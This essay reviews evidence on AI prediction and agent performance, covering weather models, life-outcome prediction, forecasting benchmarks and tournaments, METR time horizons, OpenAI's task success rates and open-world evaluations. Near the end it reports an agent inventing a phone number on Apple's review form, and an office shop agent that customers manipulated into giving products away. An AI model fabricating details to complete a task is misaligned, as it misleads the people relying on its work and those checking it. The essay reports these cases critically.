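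Most of those measures average over ordinary weather. In 2025 Sun and colleagues tested whether a learned model could predict tropical cyclones stronger than any in its training data. They trained several versions of FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, including one with all the data and one with the category 3 to 5 cyclones removed. These two were about equally accurate on global weather, but the version trained without the strong cyclones could not accurately predict category 5 storms.

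When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model still had some success forecasting category 5 storms there. It had apparently learned from strong storms in other oceans, even though its inputs identify the region. A physical model depends less on such examples because it applies the same equations to a breeze and a hurricane.

Others have found similar weaknesses. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported that the European centre's physical model was more accurate than several learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, a learned model, predicted the paths of cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better than physical models overall, but did poorly on storms that suddenly turned, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

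The models in these studies each give a single forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models that give probabilities, including GenCast, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models improved on the European centre's probabilistic system by a larger margin near cyclones than across the globe, so learned models can forecast some dangerous weather well. But their storm intensities stayed close to those in ERA5, whose coarse grid smooths out the strongest winds. Most of the 178 storms would also have had precedents in the training data, unlike the storms Sun and colleagues asked about.

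### Predicting how children's lives turn out

In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, researchers competed to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15. The outcomes were the child's grades and perseverance, whether the household suffered hardship or eviction, and whether the main carer lost a job or took job training. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), 160 teams took part, using data from a study that had followed over 4,000 families since the child's birth.

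To predict grades, the teams had the actual grades of 2,121 children and 12,942 pieces of information about each family, collected by the time the child was nine. The best model had an R² of 0.19 on children it hadn't seen, which means its squared error was 19 per cent lower than if it had predicted the average for everyone. Its typical error was only a tenth lower. The best models did about as well on hardship and much worse on the other four outcomes. They only modestly outperformed a simple formula with four variables chosen by an expert.

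The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues tried 484 from the same study in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026). These included whether a teenager had ever taken honours courses and how often she ate breakfast. The researchers trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Most outcomes were not very predictable, and even on the most predictable ones the winning models typically did little better than a very simple benchmark.

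This rules out bad luck in the choice of outcomes, but not the other explanations, because Cantrell and colleagues used the same survey, trained on at most 2,121 families and used only standard methods. Eleven yes-or-no questions can sort children into 2,048 types, about one for every child in the sample. With thousands of questions, a model can't learn how every combination of circumstances turns out by comparing children directly.

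### What the survey missed

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families to find out why predictions had failed. They chose many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the Challenge's best model had predicted. The lead interviewer for each family didn't know the prediction or the result.

One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school and had moved from the family dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His mother found out, and his grades recovered in later years. One girl, Bella, had a happy childhood until her father died, then struggled and eventually left school. Both changes happened after the survey at age nine, so the data collected by then could not have included them.

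In other cases the survey left out something important that it could have covered, such as the social network of a girl called Lola. But the important factors differed from one family to the next, and Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

Government registers offer far larger samples than surveys. Savcisens and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on Danish registers, which record the health, jobs, income and addresses of about six million people, often to the day. It predicted who would die within four years better than the models they compared it with. But death often follows illnesses that registers record, while they miss details of home life, such as a boy starting to do his schoolwork in the basement. Cantrell and colleagues, whose review of the field includes this study, conclude that predictability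 is typically low but varies with the outcome and the dataset.

### World events and ForecastBench

People forecasting politics and economics have no such population to learn from, so they have to combine loosely similar cases with current news. Language models can do this quickly. Researchers often compare these models with *superforecasters*, people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. A 2015 study found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

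*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses only questions with no known answer when the forecasts are due. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from records such as share prices. The other half are *market questions* from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

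Indistinguishable scores may still differ, and the comparison has little human data. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that 39 superforecasters had answered one set of questions in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved. The AI systems answered different questions, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's Brier score on each question.

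Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, while superforecasters normally work in teams, which do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that its comparison with human forecasters from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

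The superforecasters and many of the AI systems also saw the market price from ten days before the deadline. ForecastBench tested its own baseline models with and without this price. The table uses the benchmark's scale, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where higher is better.

| Forecaster, on market questions | Score in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Always says 50 per cent** | 50.0 |
| **Baseline models without the price** | 51.5 |
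| **Baseline models with the price** | 68.1 |
| **Repeats the price unchanged** | 70.9 |
| **Superforecasters** | 75.6 |
| **Cassi AI** | 76.6 |

Most of the baseline models' apparent skill came from the market price, and they would have done better by copying it. Of the 527 entries Dominus examined, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did demonstrably better after he corrected for multiple tests, although Cassi AI and the superforecasters came closest. The benchmark therefore largely measures how well a system adjusts a forecast that many people have already made. In practice, forecasters can often look up a market price, but not for a question that nobody is trading.

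### The Metaculus tournaments

In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026). Metaculus recruits people for its tournaments each season and hides their forecasts from the AI systems, or *bots*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means the professionals did better.

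| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| **July–September 2024** | −11.3 |
| **October–December 2024** | −8.9 |
| **January–March 2025** | −17.7 |
| **April–June 2025** | −20.0 |
| **Spring 2026** | −1.25 |
| **Summer 2026** | −0.26 |

The bots went from clearly worse than the professionals to roughly level with them within about a year. In summer 2026 the remaining gap was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). The spring comparison used 99 questions, and its 95 per cent interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been slightly better. However, four of the ten individual professionals beat all 274 bots in summer.

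The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting tournament open to anyone. Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four startups that had raised over $15 million between them.

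The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the scoring gave the most points to entrants who stayed closest to the truth for longest, which favours bots that can check the news all day. Luck also matters, because a cup has only about fifty questions, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) notes. If every event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 70 per cent will have a Brier score 0.01 lower (better) on average than one who always says 80 per cent. It would take about 340 independent questions for that difference to be twice its standard error.

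A single cup therefore can't show that its winner is the best forecaster, but the pattern across contests is better evidence. Humans took the top two places in the spring cup, while AI took the top two in summer and matched the professionals in Metaculus's separate tournament. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes the cups as closer to exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests, but still puts AI forecasters close to human performance now.

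Profits from betting are harder to interpret. One of Preseen's developers reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in the market's history. But among so many traders, a few would do extremely well by luck, and losses are rarely reported in the news.

### Practising on the past

Waiting for results is slow, so developers also run *backtests*, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened as if it didn't know the outcome. Backtests are vulnerable to *leakage*, where information from after the forecast date reaches the system. A language model may have read about the event in training, or a search may return an old web page that someone has since updated. The choice of questions can also give away the answer. When developers write questions from later newspaper articles, they are more likely to ask "Will the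 minister resign by June?" if the minister did resign.

A little leakage can produce an impressive result. On the 57 market questions that the superforecasters answered, their Brier score was 0.083, better than the market's 0.100. A system only as good as the market could match them if leakage gave it the answers to about one question in six. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which sets out Metaculus's view, says that many papers claiming to beat superforecasters rely on backtests and acknowledge leakage problems, and it does not treat their results as conclusive.

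Past questions are also useful for training, because a model can learn from them without waiting months for each result. In 2024 Halawi and colleagues had a language model write several lines of reasoning about each resolved question, kept those that led to better forecasts than the human crowd's, and trained the model on them. The complete system had a Brier score of 0.179, worse than the crowd's 0.149. In 2025 Turtel and colleagues used reinforcement learning on resolved questions to train a model with 14 billion parameters. It matched the accuracy of much larger models, and its probabilities were better calibrated, meaning they were closer to how often events happened.

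These experiments make forecasting a verifiable task, but they can't replay history as a chess program replays a game. Each question has one outcome, and a single "no" is weak evidence against a forecast of 60 per cent. Many outcomes also share a cause, so a thousand questions from 2020 may teach a model mostly about one pandemic. Developers can safely use only events that happened after the model's training text ends, so a newer model with more recent text has fewer questions left to practise on.

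### Is there a ceiling?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* that many social outcomes will stay hard to predict, however good the model. Chance events can change the course of a life, and there may be too few people on earth for a model to learn every pattern. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

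Their prediction about forecasting has held so far, since the best evidence shows AI level with skilled people and not clearly ahead. But AI was closing a large gap during that time, and drawing level doesn't show that either side has reached a limit. Chess programs were also about level with champions before surpassing them. If there is a ceiling just above the best people, the bots' progress should slow over the next few seasons.

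Others attribute poor predictions to missing data. Hindustan Times describes startups that give their systems paywalled datasets or rate news pundits' track records, although it is unclear whether these additions gave AI its advantage. For life outcomes, the Danish result shows that a large sample and detailed records can help with some predictions. Bella's and Charles's stories suggest that more data would not always help, because their lives changed after the survey.

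Meteorologists can estimate how far ahead the weather is predictable by running a physical model twice from almost identical starting points and seeing when the two forecasts diverge. Because the atmosphere amplifies tiny disturbances, detailed forecasts become useless after about 15 days. Identical twins raised together offer a rough equivalent for childhood. Suppose their grades had a correlation of 0.7. What the twins share, including genes, parents and neighbourhood, would then account for about 70 per cent of the variation in grades, so better data might explain much more than the Challenge's 19 per cent. The other 30 per cent would come from things that differ between twins, such as friends and accidents, some of which a survey could also record.

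Researchers could also measure how much the score improves as they add families. If it were still rising at 2,121 families, imperfect learning would be part of the problem. The present evidence supports a low ceiling for predicting a teenager's grades from this survey at age nine, but not for predicting grades in general, since a teacher who saw Charles's work that term could easily have predicted his result.

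Most of the evidence on forecasting world events also comes from short periods. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly the ones with the nearest deadlines, and the Metaculus Cup covers only four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still do better than AI over periods of years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

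Many practical decisions also depend on conditional questions, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. These questions are hard to score because the city either cuts the budget or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

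Astral Codex Ten asked the AI company FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, and it gave a 7 per cent chance. The result will not be known for 14 years. If the rate doesn't halve, a forecast of 7 per cent will score 0.005 and one of 20 per cent will score 0.04, but that single outcome will be weak evidence of which forecast was more reasonable in 2026.

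## How do AI agents fare on long, loosely specified real work?

A week-long research project by an AI agent is harder to score than a weather forecast, which anyone can check the next day. Someone has to judge whether the research is any good, and the person who asked for it may not have known exactly what they wanted.

The best-known measure of how agents handle long tasks is the *time horizon*, developed by the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task.

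### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has people attempt a set of software tasks and defines each task's length as the average time of the successful attempts. AI models then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a logistic curve to the models' success rates and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, as Witkin explains in the essay *Against the METR graph*.

In its simplest form, the curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the time horizon and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent time horizon is therefore one hour. These hours measure how hard the tasks are for people, and the model may finish in minutes.

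Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the rise in METR's time horizon estimates from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could show where its limit was.

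The human times are uncertain too. Some tasks had only a few successful human attempts, and others had none, so METR had to estimate their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Their doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every model's time horizon doubles, but the growth rate stays the same.

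Giving the longest tasks to faster programmers could still distort the trend. Suppose a model's time horizon, measured against ordinary programmers' times, rose from one hour to 16 in a year, which is four doublings. If the programmers METR used for its longest tasks worked twice as fast, it would record a rise from one hour to eight, which is only three doublings. ErnestScribbler could not check for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

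### What automatic scoring leaves out

METR limited its original set to tasks that a program could score. In a passage that Witkin quotes, METR acknowledges that this makes the tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements. METR also notes that the tasks involve no other agents to work with or compete against, and that few of them require careful use of a limited resource or penalise single mistakes.

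Two jobs might each take a programmer eight hours. In one, she speeds up a sorting program, and a script times the result. In the other, she decides which of her team's programs is worth speeding up. Only the sorting job could enter METR's original task set, and only it suits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a developer can use the same script to reward a model. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (2026) that benchmarks can overstate progress because any task precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to train on.

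Witkin concludes that the time horizon provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers. It does show that models have improved enormously at one kind of programming, but automatically scored tasks can't measure how much of that improvement carries over to office work.

### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published new measurements that supersede its mid-year figures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons double every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. The earlier estimate of about four months implied eightfold growth.

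According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. The added tasks are hard enough that even the best models can fail them. But having several people spend weeks on the same task is expensive, and a time horizon can't be more accurate than the human times used to calculate it.

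METR also added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models design a new evaluation of AI systems and METR's researchers score the designs, none of which they considered useful. Yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings can both be true if a model can clear the bar without producing an evaluation that METR would use. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

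Kinniment and colleagues think agents still trail experts where feedback is unclear or slow. Designing an evaluation is a good example, because the designer may not learn whether it measures anything useful until people have tried it on several models. How fast agents are improving on such tasks is much less certain. Nobody knows how far apart "clearly below" and "borderline above" are, so a change from one to the other could reflect either fast or slow progress. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

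Anthropic's *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found a similar weakness. Experienced AI safety researchers rated research proposals, discussed their disagreements and then rated the proposals again. The resulting test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that the researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher and 50 per cent for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the model's score is about two standard errors above guessing. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed.

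METR's separate study of Anthropic is also limited by its reliance on easily checked tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in development, though with great uncertainty. It warned that the index may overstate the real gain because the tasks it covers are easy to verify. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

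### Delegated research at OpenAI

A company can also measure how often agents succeed at the work its own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a post of 18 November 2026, gives estimates for its research organisation:

| Estimated time for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **2–4 hours** | 23% | 46% |
| **4–8 hours** | 13% | 35% |

Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Two figures in the table below, on technical questions and on building environments, come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). *Inference* means running a trained model to produce answers.

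| Kind of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| **Monitoring training runs** | 79% |
| **Answering technical questions** | 72% |
| **Launching training runs** | 35% |
| **Building environments for training and evaluation** | 29% |
| **Writing code for inference and serving** | 25% |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post from September, explains how the company estimated success. It grouped tasks by how long a person would probably need, and an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. The technology writer Ramez Naam says in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so the two sets may not be comparable. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

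The September figures also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can change the success rate a lot. If 30 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 40 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. As in the lender's case, the missing outcomes may differ from the recorded ones.

OpenAI warned that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). In principle, such changes could explain the whole rise or hide an even larger improvement. The next table uses invented figures for two kinds of request, routine and hard, that would take a person the same amount of time.

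| | Routine share of requests | Success on routine requests | Success on hard requests | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **March** | 26% | 60% | 10% | 23% |
| **October, if agents are no better but requests are easier** | 72% | 60% | 10% | 46% |
| **October, if agents are better but requests are harder** | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |

As researchers learn what agents are good at, they will send them more of that work, which raises the success rate, but they will also try harder problems as they come to trust the agents, which lowers it. To separate these effects from improvement in the agents themselves, OpenAI could give October's agents a sample of requests saved from March.

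Agents that fail more than half the time can still be worth using. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds 46 per cent of the time, and checking its work takes half an hour. Delegating then saves her an average of 0.46 × 3 − 0.5, or about 0.9 hours. If checking takes an hour and a half, she loses a little time on average. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

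### Does feedback explain which tasks succeed?

In OpenAI's table, agents had their lowest success rate on code for inference and serving, and one of their highest on answering technical questions. We would not expect this if agents are best at work with clear and fast feedback, because a program can test code, and checking an answer is often harder than running a test.

Part of the explanation may be that tests capture only some of what this code has to do. Besides giving the right output, it has to run fast on thousands of processors and cope with sudden demand. A developer can't give an agent a thousand attempts at that on a live system. Repeatedly launching large training runs is also impractical, because each attempt ties up expensive machines. Someone who builds a training environment finds out how good it is only after a model has trained in it. The low scores for these tasks fit the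 idea that agents do worst where practice is slow or expensive, even if a program can eventually check the result.

But the same figures can be explained without any difference in feedback. If an agent gets each step right 97.7 per cent of the time, it completes 79 per cent of ten-step tasks and only 25 per cent of 59-step tasks. A monitoring agent may also get credit for reporting that nothing is wrong, which is true of most healthy training runs.

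Faults in code are also easier to see. Suppose agents succeed 60 per cent of the time at both coding and answering questions. If people notice every coding failure but only half of the wrong answers, the measured success rate will be 60 per cent for coding and 80 per cent for answering questions. Agents can therefore appear to do worse at work that is easier to check, even when their true success rates are the same.

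OpenAI's figures alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. It would help to compare jobs of similar length within one type of work, such as inference code that has a quick, thorough test and inference code that engineers can judge only after a week of use.

Researchers' accounts fit the feedback explanation better. Infobae reports complaints that agents lack "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Researchers who worked on the early training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November post, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

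### Whole projects and single trials

A success rate on tasks of a few hours doesn't show whether an agent can complete a whole project. To find out, some researchers run what Kapoor and colleagues call *open-world evaluations*. These evaluations typically use one or a few long tasks in real settings, allow people to help when an agent gets stuck, and rely on a close reading of what the agent did instead of an average score. They can correct benchmark results that overstate an agent's ability because the tasks are tidy, or understate it because a website blocked the agent with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors.

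In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They deliberately kept the programming easy, but the agent also had to sign the app, put a privacy policy on a web page, fill in Apple's forms and get through Apple's review. It succeeded, but it lost track of where its login details were stored and made up a phone number for the review form. One of these errors required a person to step in. The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took $25 of that, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had made a decision.

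App review gives clear but late feedback, and the agent handled the delay, though wastefully. The invented phone number is more worrying. A form accepts any number in the right format, so the agent could complete that step without doing it properly, and a test that checked only whether Apple published the app would have missed this.

Kapoor and colleagues also review ten earlier open-world evaluations. In one, Claude spent about $20,000 writing a *compiler*, a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Standard test suites for compilers already existed, so Claude could find many of its mistakes by itself. It had more trouble running a small shop in Anthropic's office, where customers, unlike a test suite, could set out to mislead it. An early version lost money because it planned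 poorly and gave excessive discounts. A later version reported a profit each week, but journalists at the Wall Street Journal still persuaded it to give its products away.

A single success shows that something is possible, so these experiments are useful as early warnings. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the app a month before publishing, because the same method could flood its store with spam. But one success is weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that succeeds only 5 per cent of the time will sometimes succeed on its first attempt. Estimating a success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 attempts, which would cost about $100,000 for the app and $2 million for the compiler. Human help makes the result even harder to interpret, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers state in advance how much help they will allow and publish the record of what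 the agent did.

### How far do benchmarks overstate real work?

Naam argues that benchmarks overstate, by a very large factor, the length of real tasks that agents can complete. He estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. By his calculation, the 80 per cent time horizons from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. He says the gap is growing.

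Naam extrapolates the longer figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. He uses a rule of thumb that every five-point rise in the index doubles the 80 per cent time horizon. The longest 80 per cent time horizon he cites from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times his figure for OpenAI, though it is for an older model from another company.

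Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times generally skilled programmers who are new to the problem, and Naam says METR recognised that a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might therefore count as more than two and a half hours on METR's scale. If the full factor of ten applied, the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps would shrink to about threefold and fourfold. OpenAI could find the right factor by timing outside programmers on a sample of its researchers' requests.

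Agents also often get less context in real work than in benchmarks. A benchmark task has to include everything a newcomer needs, but a researcher may write "run it again with the other dataset" and expect a colleague to understand. What the researcher means is then hidden from the agent. Better notes or access to old conversations could reveal it without any change to the model, much as better memory settings raised scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. However, an employer may still expect the agent to work out what a colleague means as part of the job.

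Unclear requests distort an 80 per cent time horizon more than a 50 per cent one. Suppose that 15 per cent of requests are impossible as written, and that the earlier model completes 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 80 per cent of one-hour tasks when the request is possible. To succeed at 80 per cent of all requests, it has to complete 94 per cent of the possible ones, which it can do only on tasks of up to 15 minutes. Its 80 per cent time horizon therefore falls by three-quarters, while its 50 per cent time horizon falls by 30 per cent, from 4 hours to 2.8. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests and for faulty tools, but he acknowledges that the size of this correction is uncertain.

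The choice of success rate also affects how fast AI agents seem to improve at real work. OpenAI's success rates for March and October allow a rough calculation. It uses the same kind of curve as METR and places each group of tasks at its middle length on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50% success** | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
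| **80% success** | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 18 months |

These estimates rest on only two success rates for each month, and the 80 per cent figures lie far below the two-to-eight-hour range of the data. Any bias from changes in delegation also affects them. Still, they show how Naam can find very slow growth in the same data that OpenAI presents as rapid progress. Agents became much more likely to complete long tasks but only slightly more reliable on short ones, perhaps because many of the remaining short-task failures come from unclear requests or faulty tools.

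If agents improved as fast on real work as on METR's tasks, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about 18 months. If their capability on real work doubled every five months instead of every 3.6, it would still grow about fivefold each year on this measure, but the gap would nearly double each year.
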